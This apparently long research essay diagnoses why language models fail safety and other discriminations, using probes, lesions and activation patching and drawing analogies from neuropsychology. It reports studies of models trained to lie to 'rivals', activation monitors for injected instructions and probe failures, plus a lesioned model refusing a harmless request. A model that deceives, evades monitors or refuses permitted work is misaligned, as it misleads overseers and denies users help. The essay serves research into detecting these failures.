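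The location of a lesion made a difference. Feed-forward damage led more often to vague or formulaic text that strayed from the prompt, and attention damage to problems with fluency and the form of words. But the models did not resemble the patients closely:

| Symptom | Human speech samples | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
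| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

In a smaller set of texts that human experts scored, 50 of 306 human samples matched the template for a classical type of aphasia, while none of the 255 model samples did. Roll and colleagues accept, as Wang and colleagues reported, that some lesions resemble one type of aphasia more than another, but they conclude that the differences outweigh the resemblance. Replacing weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results, so the choice of zero does not explain the finding.

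Roll and colleagues advise treating a lesion's profile of symptoms as "a controlled stress test of model behavior", not as a description of what the damaged component normally does. One of their examples shows why safety researchers should follow this advice. A model with damaged attention was describing a harmless picture of a girl in a park when it broke off with "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request". They recorded this as straying off topic. A researcher counting refusals would have recorded a false alarm, and might have concluded that the damaged matrix helps the model recognize harmless requests.

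*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) tries to separate aphasia-like speech from "model scrambles", which are malfunctions such as stray brackets and endless loops. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize healthy speech, types of aphasia and model scrambles. They then removed attention heads one at a time until the classifier assigned the text to the desired type, and restored any heads whose removal turned out to be unnecessary. This worked in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type. Other methods learned from patients' transcripts which heads to remove and used the classifier only to refine the result. The best of these worked in ten combinations. The sets of heads for different types overlapped considerably.

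A search of this kind shows that some lesion can produce a given pattern of behavior, but it doesn't rule out other causes. A safety researcher could similarly remove heads from a successful checkpoint until it failed on the same requests as an earlier one. The match would suggest where to look. But the two checkpoints could give the same answers for different reasons, because the earlier one may never have learned the feature that removing the heads destroyed in the later one.

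## Is the information missing, or was the feature never learned?

A model that learned the distinction and was then damaged may fail exactly the same requests as a model that never learned it. Ablating the failing model rarely distinguishes the two cases, because its performance is already too low to drop much further (the floor problem). A researcher has to examine both the input and the model's internal states. It makes sense to start with the input, since no model can respond to a difference that its input lacks.

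### What an ideal observer could do

An *ideal observer* is an imaginary decision-maker that knows how often each kind of person sends each possible text, and makes the best possible use of that knowledge. No real model can do better on average. Its odds that a request is harmful are

odds after reading = [P(text | harmful) / P(text | harmless)] × odds before reading

P(text | harmful) is the probability that someone with a harmful purpose would send exactly this text. If a pharmacist and a poisoner type the same question about a painkiller, the odds of a harmful purpose are the same for both, whatever the value of the fraction, so even an ideal observer has a d′ of zero for telling them apart.

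More often, a text carries some information but not enough. Suppose 30% of poisoners and 1% of pharmacists mention that nobody must notice, and their requests are otherwise the same. With equal numbers of each, the best policy is to refuse only the requests that include this remark, which is correct 64.5% of the time. A model that scores 64% is therefore close to the best possible result, even though its score looks poor.

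Further processing cannot raise the limit. A model computes its internal states from the text, so the states can depend on the asker's purpose only through the text. Information theory calls this the *data processing inequality*:

I(purpose; state) ≤ I(purpose; text)

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a text cannot increase the mutual information between the text and the writer's purpose, so extra layers or a longer chain of reasoning cannot recover a purpose that the text does not reveal.

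The ideal observer also knows what every name refers to, so it would tell the new opioid from the new soft drink by their different invented names. If a model confuses the two, the information is present but the model hasn't learned the feature that separates them.

### Testing for missing information

Nobody can build an ideal observer for ordinary language, but if any classifier can separate the two kinds of request from their text alone, the text must differ in some way. A very simple classifier may be enough. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from single words and short phrases, to distinguish collections of harmful requests from collections of ordinary ones. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%.

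The difference may have nothing to do with harm, though. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that some of their earlier test prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and that the same requests appeared in both the training and test data. A classifier could have scored well on these prompts without using any information about harm. In a later study they fixed the numbering and kept all versions of a request together in either the training or the test data. The classifier also has to separate the particular pairs that the model fails on, which is usually much harder than separating two whole collections.

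A classifier's failure is weaker evidence that information is missing than its success is that the information is present. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on weighted word counts, then applied it unchanged to requests from another source. Its *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, was 0.607, where 0.5 is chance. Probes on models' internal states reached 0.873 to 0.886. If the scores for harmful and harmless cases are normally distributed with equal variance, d′ is √2 × z(AUROC), or about 0.4 for the word counts and 1.6 to 1.7 for the probes. The internal states can't contain more information about harm than the text does, so the text must have contained most of what the word counts missed.

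A researcher should therefore try stronger readers, such as a more capable language model or a human expert, before concluding that information is missing. These readers need to see exactly the text that reached the failing model. If the surrounding software cut off the first half of a conversation, an expert who sees the whole conversation will not notice that the model was missing information.

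The other test is to add the fact that might be missing. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the painkiller questions from both poisoners and pharmacists. When the prompt gives each person's verified occupation, the model still refuses 60% of the poisoners' questions but only 5% of the pharmacists', so its d′ rises from zero to about 1.9. Refusal rates alone would be misleading, because adding even a blank image to a prompt can shift the model's criterion for refusing. A prompt with an irrelevant sentence of the same length is therefore a useful comparison.

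An improvement still does not prove that the original text lacked the fact. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses prompts in which one queue holds 74 items, another holds 21, and a flag equals 1 if the first queue is shorter. The flag's value can be worked out from the text. A model that cannot compare the queues would also do better if the prompt stated the flag's value, because it would no longer need to make the comparison. Missing information is the better explanation only if strong readers fail on the original text too. If the model still fails when the prompt states the fact, missing information cannot be the whole cause.

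### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

If the input contains the information needed for the discrimination but a probe on the model's internal states performs at chance, the model may never have learned the feature, although a probe can also miss a feature that the model has learned.

A probe may read the wrong layer. In the queue task, Jayabahu's probe for the flag stayed at chance through layer 16 of a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, then rose to an AUROC of 1.000 in later layers. When the prompt stated the value, a probe could read it by layer 4. A probe may also read the wrong token position. Model families put different numbers of tokens between the user's message and the reply, so a probe that reads three tokens before the answer reads a different kind of token in Llama than in Gemma.

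A linear probe can also miss a feature that depends on a combination of other features. Let a be 1 if the first queue is the longer, and let b be 1 if the rule asks for the shorter. The flag is then 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. A linear probe computes ua + vb and predicts 1 if the sum exceeds a cut-off t. To get every case right, it would need u > t, v > t, 0 ≤ t and u + v ≤ t. This is impossible, because the first two conditions make u + v greater than 2t, which is at least t when t is not negative. If a state recorded a and b separately and nothing else, the AUROC of any linear probe for the flag would be exactly 0.5. The state would contain the information needed to compute the flag, but a linear probe could not extract it. A later layer might still combine a and b, which is another reason to probe every layer.

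Too little data has the same effect. A linear probe on a state of 3,584 numbers has 3,584 weights, so with 200 training requests it can usually fit even random labels perfectly. It may then do badly on new requests even though the feature is present. A small test set adds noise, since with 50 requests the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is seven points.

Planting a signal tests whether a probe can detect one at all. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) added or subtracted a random direction in a model's internal states and trained a monitor to identify which they had done. The monitor succeeded, even though the text contained no information about the change. A monitor that finds a strong planted signal can still miss a weak natural one, so researchers should vary the planted signal's strength, as Oldfield,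 Im and colleagues did.

### When truth seemed to disappear

An unsuitable training set can do more than weaken a probe. It can make a feature look absent, or even hidden.

Jayabahu's main experiments used a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt assigns two letters to the two values, so the model cannot succeed by always choosing the same letter. After training by reward, a Gemma model gave every rival a false answer in the evaluation. Jayabahu then trained a probe on ally trials to decode the bit from the model's final-layer states. On rival trials, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.006 over three training runs.

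A score of 0.006 means that the probe ranked nearly every pair of cases backwards, which it could not do without information related to the truth. If the model had stopped representing the truth when it lied, the probe should have scored about 0.5.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials the bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so the training data cannot determine which of them the probe tracks. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. On rival trials the two are opposites, so any pair ranked wrongly for the bit is ranked correctly for the prescribed answer. The probe's AUROC of 0.006 for the bit therefore becomes 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A new probe, trained on both ally and rival trials, decoded the bit with an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs.

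The new probe had about 700 training examples instead of 350, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. Jayabahu also notes that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading information copied from the prompt rather than anything the model worked out. The queue task partly addresses this, but no model reliably deceived its rivals in that task. Aliasing also does not always reverse a probe. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969.

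The same ambiguity arises with safety probes if every harmful request in their training data also looks different from the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were over 98% accurate on the kinds of requests they were trained on, but lost most of this ability on new collections. One probe, on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, flagged about 10% of a new set of harmless instructions and none of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

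Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of requests with something harmless and keeping the structure, so that instructions for a bomb became instructions for bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned requests. When the researchers also reworded the cleaned requests, the probes flagged at most about 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mainly capture trigger words and the form of an instruction, not harm.

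That is a fair description of those probes, but it doesn't show that the models lack a feature for harm. The probes could fit their training data without distinguishing harm from the form of a request, just as the ally trials didn't separate the truth from the prescribed answer. A better test of whether the models represent harm would be to train new probes on the original and cleaned requests together, then test them on topics from neither set.

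### Probes that succeed without the feature

The opposite error, in which a probe suggests a feature the model never learned, has several sources. On the original test sets, Wang and colleagues' probes would have suggested a well-learned feature for harm. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, where the model took on different personas, response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.995 for Llama, so a probe that detected only length would have looked excellent. *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (2025) gives an example from grammar. Its experiments used five sets of 100 sentences, each set containing one construction, so any subdivision within a set was false by design. Models still produced such subdivisions, and probing would have confirmed constructions that don't exist.

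A flexible probe can also learn the distinction from its own training labels. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed the *control task*. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 grammatical tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The language model could not have learned these arbitrary tags in training, so the probe has to memorize them. *Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are results for states from ELMo, a language model from 2018:

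| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three look equally good on the real task, but the large network could have done nearly as well by memorizing. Dropout, which switches off random inputs or units during training, is the most common way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

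For a safety discrimination, a researcher could randomly label 200 substances "dangerous" or "harmless" and train the same probe on requests that mention them. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones may also be memorization. The researcher could also test the probe trained on real labels with substances left out of its training data. Memorized labels wouldn't help with these, so the probe can succeed only if the model's states represent danger more generally.

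*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes a premise of control tasks, that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. A method that probes by prompting the model reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective method tested by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other results suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's own figures suggest that accuracy on random labels depends partly on the model's states. Their linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with ELMo's first layer but 65.2% with its second, and these scores should be equal if the probe alone were responsible. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a result, but it does not measure the probe alone. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network gives a second baseline.

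Oldfield and colleagues show how much a powerful monitor can do without the original internal states. Their monitors were small trained additions to a model's weights, active only after a conversation had ended, which predicted whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed the model's answer. With access to the original run, they reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in four models. When the model instead reprocessed the same text, repackaged as a single message, monitors trained on that run reached 0.95 to 0.97. The original computations never added more than 0.014 over the best such control. A monitor like this can show that the text is informative, but its success is poor evidence that the model had represented the answer when it responded. (The model may, of course, compute similar states each time it reads the text.)

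### A model that lost what it knew

A failed probe is more convincing when the same method works on a closely related model. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, converted Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 752-million-parameter model, to *ternary* weights, so each converted weight can take only three values. After further training on 72.4 million tokens to help it recover, the converted model scored 22.97% on MMLU, a multi-subject exam with four options per question.

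That score could have come from a problem with the model's output, because it had answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions. To check whether the model still had the knowledge despite this bias, Malik and colleagues trained a linear probe on final-layer states from 8,000 other questions. On the 14,042 test questions, the probe identified the correct option 43.76% of the time in the original model and 26.68% in the converted one. After some supervised training, which made the converted model favor "A" much less, the probe's accuracy was 26.19%. They had first tested the probe on artificial states, where it scored 100% when the answer was linearly encoded and about chance when it was not.

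With so many questions, 26.19% is about three standard errors above the nominal chance level of 25%. But answering "A" nearly every time scored about 23%, so one of the other letters must be correct for nearly 26% of the questions. A probe that always chose that letter would do almost as well, so there is little sign of any remaining knowledge.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the conversion had largely destroyed the specialist knowledge, not just kept it from reaching the output. Their other measurements rule out a general collapse of the internal states. The states' effective rank, roughly the number of directions they use, was 602 in the converted model after supervised training and 558 in the original. Further training also raised the converted model's accuracy at judging the sentiment of reviews from 61.9% to 89.8%. However, a linear probe on the final layer could miss knowledge in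 earlier layers or in a nonlinear form. The probe also had to predict the letter of the correct option, so it would fail if the model still encoded the fact but no longer connected it with a letter. Malik and colleagues tested only one amount of recovery training, so their results cannot show how much of the loss was permanent.

The probe showed that the information was absent after conversion, but it could not have shown whether the model had it before. We can tell only because the original model still exists. For a safety feature, whether the information was lost or never learned affects what else we can infer.

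### Developmental disorders and brain damage

The converted model resembles a stroke patient, since it lost something it had learned. A model that never learned a feature is more like a child with a developmental disorder, and psychologists have argued over whether the logic of dissociations applies to such children.

Jackson and Coltheart defended applying dissociation methods to developmental disorders. They separated the *proximal* cause of a deficit, which is what is wrong with the system now, from its *distal* cause, which is how the fault arose. An adult after a stroke and a child with dyslexia may both have a faulty route from letters to sounds, and Jackson and Coltheart held that the same tests can reveal it in either.

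Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, answered that the comparison depends on an assumption they call *Residual Normality*, that the rest of the system develops normally despite the deficit. They tested how far it holds in artificial networks. In one simulation, they trained a network on the past tenses of 500 invented verbs and damaged it either before or after training:

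| Damage | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing connections | 80% lowered regular verbs to about 90% correct | 2.5% had about the same effect |
| Adding noise to the hidden units | A standard deviation of 0.2 prevented all learning | Some ability remained even at 0.7 |
| Making units respond more sharply | Little effect | Irregular verbs fell from 100% to 30% |

Among networks with matching scores on regular verbs, those that lost connections before training did worse on irregular verbs and better on new ones than those that lost them afterwards. Removing connections after training deletes stored knowledge, whereas removing them beforehand leaves less capacity for learning, and regular verbs then take up the capacity that irregular ones need.

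A second simulation used two routes, a direct one that learned regular verbs more easily and an indirect one that was better at irregular verbs. When Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith damaged one route before training, the other took over part of its function and performance on all kinds of verb got worse, so Residual Normality did not hold. It could hold in a system whose parts cannot take over each other's functions, for example if one pathway records only what an object is and another only where it is.

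Their example of Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, shows what an ordinary test can miss. People with the syndrome scored in the normal range on face recognition, so researchers took the ability to be intact. Closer study found that they did better on faces with one distinctive facial feature than on faces recognized by the arrangement of features, while the comparison group showed no such difference. Similarly, a model without a feature for harmful intent might refuse most harmful requests by recognizing suspicious words. Its benchmark score would look normal, and only requests with misleading words would expose the difference. Ablating the feature in a model that had learned it would not reproduce this pattern, because that model never had to develop the substitute.

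*How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003) disputes the argument, saying that no developmental disorder provides empirical evidence of a fundamentally different architecture and that the available evidence supports Residual Normality. The simulations show only that some learning systems violate this assumption, not that children do. But language models are artificial networks too, so the simulations are closer to them than to children.

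McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, agreed with Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith and extended the warning to adult patients. They repeated the first simulation with two networks, each with a different fault from the start of training. One network lacked 80% of its connections. The other was trained on examples in which the regular past-tense ending was missing 60% of the time, as if a child often failed to hear it.

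| Network | Regular verbs | Irregular verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Few connections | 75% | 22% |
| Ending often missing in training | 38% | 97% |

The two impaired networks form a cross-over double dissociation, although the intact network has a single system for all verbs. In the second fault, information missing during training led to a failure to learn. A developer could cause the same failure by removing system prompts from the training examples. The model would then see the same request answered in one example and refused in another for no visible reason, and it might never learn to use the system prompt, even if one is always present in later use.

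### Training as a test

Training can separate some of these possibilities. If training a model on pairs of similar requests raises its d′ on new pairs whose text contains no accidental cues, the information was not missing. If d′ stays near zero, the information is more likely to be missing, but the training may instead have been too short or used too few examples.

Improvement alone does not show that the feature was new, so a researcher also has to probe the checkpoint from before training. If a probe separates the two kinds of request with an AUROC of 0.52 before training and 0.97 afterwards, the model probably learned the feature during training. An AUROC of 0.95 before training would mean that the feature was already there.

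To compare two checkpoints, one can train a new probe on each or apply one frozen probe to both. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) warns that activation monitors are tied to how a specific checkpoint arranges its internal states, so a frozen probe may fail because the feature has moved. New probes can also mislead. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 different system prompts in the ally-and-rival game. Probes trained separately on each prompt's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival trials, while a single frozen probe, trained under another prompt, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both had been perfect on ally trials. Someone who saw only the new probes' results would have thought that the prompts changed what the model represented.

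The frozen probe can do worse than a new one. When Jayabahu trained a probe on trials that stated the bit and applied it to the queue task, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. Using both is therefore safest. An unlearned feature is a plausible diagnosis if both probes stay at chance at every layer and the new probe's training data included cases of harm without its usual signs, or of those signs without harm.

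With a small open model, a researcher can also create a known case for comparison by training one copy on pairs that teach the distinction and another copy for the same amount of time without them. If the probe finds the feature only in the first copy, it can detect at least this kind of failure to learn, so a null result on the model under diagnosis is stronger evidence that the model lacks the feature. If the probe finds the feature in both copies, the original model had probably already learned it.

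## Is the feature represented but not used in the answer?

Sometimes a probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones while the model responds to both in the same way. If the probe is sound, the input contains the information and the model has learned the feature, so the model seems to fail only in using the feature to answer. Clinicians drew similar conclusions about patients who knew more than they could show. Critics of those conclusions proposed another explanation, which also applies to language models.

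### Lost knowledge or lost access

A patient who cannot name a picture of an ostrich may have lost his knowledge of ostriches, or he may still have it but be unable to retrieve it. Warrington and Shallice proposed signs for telling the two apart. According to *From Augustine of Hippo's Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy*, they held that performance varies when the problem is access. The patient might name the ostrich on Monday and fail on Tuesday, whereas a patient who has lost the knowledge should fail every time.

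Cues can also help distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge a patient can't access. *The semantic storage loss score* describes a test in which an examiner shows a patient 64 pictures and offers the first two sounds of any name the patient can't produce, such as "os" for the ostrich. The patient also matches words with pictures of the same items. A patient who fails an item on both tasks, even with the cue, has probably lost the knowledge of it. By contrast, *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* reports that patients with semantic aphasia, whose knowledge seems to survive, perform inconsistently and benefit a great deal from cues.

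The same patient can have both lost knowledge and poor access to what remains. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three patients who failed certain items on both naming and matching, which suggests lost knowledge. They also named far fewer of the remaining pictures when each appeared for 20 milliseconds instead of 300, which suggests poor access. *Varieties of semantic ‘access’ deficit in Wernicke’s aphasia and semantic aphasia* points out that "access" is ambiguous. A patient may be unable to get from a spoken word to its meaning, or may reach the meaning but have poor control over what he retrieves.

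In 1993, Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza made the more basic objection that these signs did not follow from any explicit theory of how the mind stores and retrieves knowledge. For example, a damaged store might leave a trace so weak that success varies from day to day, and a completely severed route to an intact store would produce consistent failure that no cue would help.

Consistency is even less useful for diagnosing a language model, because a model that always chooses its most probable response gives the same answer to the same request, whatever is wrong with it. Cues are more informative, provided they don't supply the missing fact. The model that solved many more mathematics problems once its reply began with "Okay" evidently had an ability it was not using. But if a model answers a question about violence correctly only after the prompt adds "this is a video game", it may have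 lacked that information.

### Recognition without awareness

The patients in Farah's example have *prosopagnosia*, an inability to recognize faces. They cannot name familiar faces but respond to them in indirect tests. *Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations as Evidence for “Covert Recognition” in Prosopagnosia* describes the most widely used of these tests, in which patients learn names for faces they once knew. Some learn the correct names more easily than incorrect ones, although they say they recognize none of the faces.

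In *Understanding covert recognition*, Burton, Young and colleagues supported a version of the view that patients like PH still have a working recognition system and have only lost access to it. By changing one set of connections in a computer model of face recognition, they reproduced the behavior of PH, who performed normally on indirect tests.

Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, tested the alternative, that the recognition system itself is damaged, by lesioning the visual part of a simple network. The damaged network still showed covert recognition in three kinds of task, so covert recognition does not require an intact system. Relearning shows why an indirect test might be easier to pass. Weights that can no longer produce a name may still be closer to the right values for that name than for a new one, so the network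 relearns the old name faster.

Young and Burton (1999), in *Simulating face recognition*, objected that the network by Farah and colleagues could simulate only the data it was built to simulate. The model by Burton and colleagues usually coped with tests beyond its original scope. A later reply by Burton and Young, *Simulation and explanation*, listed the remaining disputes, including how to explain *provoked overt recognition*, in which a patient can openly recognize faces for a time under suitable conditions. The network by Farah and colleagues may therefore be a poor model of face recognition in general, but it still shows that the gap between covert and overt tests has at least two possible causes.

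### A weak representation can look unread

A probe resembles a covert test, since it may detect a feature too weak to affect the model's answer. Suppose harmful requests shift a model's internal state by s units along some direction, and the state also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that reads this direction has a d′ of s. To produce the answer, the model multiplies the state by a weight w and adds irrelevant influences, such as the wording, with a standard deviation of 3. The answer's sensitivity is then

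d′ = ws / √(w² + 9)

| | s | w | d′ of the probe | d′ of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful model | 8 | 1 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Weak representation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Weak readout | 8 | 0.25 | 8 | 0.7 |

The two failing models give almost equally poor answers, and in both the probe does much better than the answer. But only the model with the weak readout has a representation that its answer doesn't use. In the other model, the gap is a resource artifact, because the probe and the answer depend on the same weak signal and the probe needs less of it. A probe with a d′ of 2 has an AUROC of 0.92, which could easily be mistaken for proof that the model has learned the feature well.

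Activation patching can distinguish the two failing models. If a researcher replaces each one's internal states with those of the successful model, the answer's d′ rises to 2.5 in the model with the weak representation, because its readout works. The answer's d′ stays at 0.7 in the model with the weak readout, whose states were already good enough.

Another clue is a negative d′ for the answer. Shrinking s moves the answer's d′ toward zero, but only a negative w can make it negative. A model that reliably ranks harmless requests as more harmful than harmful ones must therefore be using some information about the difference, but in the wrong direction.

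### Answers that rank texts backwards

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found many answers of this kind when he asked models whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The correct answer is known and the model reads the whole text before answering, though the task is not itself a safety discrimination. He tested six *base models*, trained mainly to predict text, and the assistants their developers made from them by further training, or *post-training*. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters.

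The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. The human chat messages came from students who had never published them, so no model could have seen them in training. Laubrock scored each text by subtracting the log-probability of the answer "Mensch" (human) from that of "KI" (AI), then calculated d′ from the AUROC of these scores. A positive d′ means that AI texts tended to score higher.

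| d′ | Chats | Newspaper | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using word frequencies | 1.73 | near the maximum of 3.14 | near the maximum of 3.73 |
| Probes, median | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Answers of base models | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −0.12 to 1.64 |
| Answers of post-trained models | −0.81 to 0.28 | −1.01 to 0.07 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The word-frequency classifier shows that the texts contained the necessary information, and the probes show that the models' internal states preserved it. Yet most answers were near or below chance. The lowest newspaper score, −1.01, came from the post-trained Qwen3 model and corresponds to an AUROC of 0.24, where chance is 0.5.

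A badly placed criterion cannot explain this, because moving the criterion doesn't change the order of the texts. In 23 of 36 conditions, the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so someone who looked only at those answers might have blamed the criterion alone.

Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average across the six model families, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The average decrease was similar across three versions of the prompt, at 0.29, but individual results depended heavily on the wording. Only eight of the 18 combinations of model and text type showed a decrease with all three versions.

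Post-training also changed how the models used a stated base rate. When the prompt changes the share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer's log-odds should rise by 2.77 (ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8)) for every text. The base models' log-odds rose by 0.18 to 1.40, while those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 3.67 to 10.93. Part of the difference arose because post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general.

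### Did the models represent authorship at all?

The below-chance answers do not prove that the models represented authorship and reversed it in their answers. Probes that Laubrock trained on the newspaper segments also ranked the chat texts in the wrong order, with a median d′ of about −0.5 in the two Gemma models. Some properties that mark AI writing in a newspaper evidently mark human writing in a chat, so a model that applied one rule to both would do well on one and below chance on the other.

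The chat answers fit this explanation. Most post-trained models treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI writing, but the students used more adjectives and long words than the AI did. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and elaborate, though he could not test this directly.

If a learned feature has to track the difference between AI and human texts across new kinds of example, these models had no general feature for authorship. A separate classifier for each genre could identify AI texts from the models' internal states, and much of that information was ordinary word choice. Even a probe on the average input to the first layer, before any processing by the network, reached a d′ of 1.48 on the chats. The models could therefore have a representation of how AI newspaper articles differ from human ones that they don't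 use in their answers, yet have learned no feature for AI authorship in general.

Putting 16 correctly labeled texts before each question as a cue reliably raised d′ in eight of 11 conditions on the chats and four of six on the textbook summaries, but two examples hardly helped. The labels showed the models which properties to associate with which answer, so at least part of the failure lay in that association. In all five comparisons, the post-trained model still did worse than its base model, so the examples did not undo the effect of post-training.

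A result on another task counts against the explanation that the probe and the answer both rely on a single weak signal. Laubrock also asked the models whether hotel reviews were genuine. After post-training, the probe's d′ for the larger Gemma model fell from 3.01 to 2.57, while the answer's d′ rose from 0.52 to 0.86. If both changes are reliable, one signal cannot explain them, since weakening it would not improve the answer. This is the logic of a cross-over double dissociation, with the base and post-trained models in place of two patients. By contrast, a weaker representation could explain the OLMo 3 model's results on a test of general facts, where the probe's d′ fell from 1.89 to 1.64 and the answer's fell from 1.61 to 1.34.

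### Where post-training changed the models

Laubrock looked for the source of the change in two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers had released checkpoints from each stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, most of the decline occurred during *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. For Apertus, d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.04.

In *model stitching*, a researcher joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. When the first eight of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model, d′ was 0.59. With the sources swapped, it was −0.50. The early layers' weights therefore mattered, even though one might expect a readout fault to lie in the last few layers. But both results fall outside the range of the two original models, so the stitching itself must also have affected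 d′. On a factual task where fine-tuning had barely changed performance, stitched models stayed within or close to the original range.

Activation patching then showed which positions accounted for the change. At layer 16, replacing the base model's states for the text with the fine-tuned model's left d′ at 0.43. Replacing its states for the question and answer cue, which came after the text, lowered d′ to −0.42. Putting base states at those later positions in the fine-tuned model raised its d′ from −0.04 to 0.41. So by the middle of the network, the two checkpoints differed in what information had moved from the text to the later positions.

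Exchanging the text's states had no effect at any layer in OLMo 2, but in Apertus it transferred 22% to 46% of the decline to the base model at layers 2 to 12. Fine-tuning thus changed both how Apertus represented the text and how it used that representation. Patching also cannot show which computation caused the difference, because by layer 16 the later positions already contain information from the text.

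### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Laubrock used 748 pairs of true and false negated statements from a public collection, so this part of his work is reproducible. The maximum possible d′ was 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Answer, base | Answer, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
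| Apertus | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models seem to be clear cases of a feature that is represented but not used in the answer. Probes separated true from false perfectly, but the models' answers did not, and fine-tuning fixed the answers. Laubrock concludes that every model had combined the fact with the negation and that some base models failed to use the result.

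But his probes could have succeeded without any such combination. In a set that contains only negated statements, a statement is true exactly when the city and country do not match. A probe can reach the maximum by detecting whether they match and reversing the result, without using the word "not". The same aliasing problem made probe results misleading in the ally-and-rival game. A base model could have represented whether the city and country match without representing whether the negated sentence is true.

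A further test supports this suspicion. When Laubrock trained probes on plain statements and applied them to negated ones, the probes tended to rank false statements above true ones in both base models, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After fine-tuning, d′ rose to 0.69 and 3.05. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the models to represent truth in a way that covers both kinds of statement, which would mean that the base models failed because they had not learned this feature. One could decide between the explanations by training a single probe on plain and negated statements together and testing it on the base models with statements about new cities.

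Patching suggests that the two models also had different faults. In OLMo 2, inserting the fine-tuned model's states for the statement alone at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement, although all the layers above belonged to the base model. The base model's readout could evidently use a better representation. This result also held when the question came after the statement, so the model must have learned to encode negated statements differently, regardless of the question. In Apertus, the same patch produced at most 23% of the improvement, while patching the positions after the statement produced 96% by layer 10. A developer who saw only the probe and answer scores would have given both models the same diagnosis.

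### Changing the readout with 2,000 labels

Laubrock tested whether training can change a readout directly by fine-tuning copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations, plus about 2,000 judgments of German news texts. Some copies received correct authorship labels, some received random ones, and others judged the topic of the same texts instead. The table gives the sensitivity of each group's authorship answers, averaged over three training runs.

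| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Random labels | Topic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
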